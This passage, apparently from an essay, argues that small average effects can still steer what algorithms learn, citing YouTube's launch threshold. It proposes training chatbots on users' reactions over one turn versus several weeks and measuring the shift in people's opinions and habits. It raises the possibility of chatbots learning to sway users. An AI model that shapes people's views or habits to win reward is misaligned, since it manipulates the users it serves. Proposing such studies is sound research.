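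An average effect that would matter little to a voter can still influence what an algorithm learns. YouTube considered a gain of nearly 1% in views enough to justify a launch, and an algorithm with enough data can reinforce an advantage too small for any user to notice. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to train chatbots on real people's reactions, crediting replies for reactions over one turn in one group and over several weeks in another, and measure how each group's opinions and habits change.
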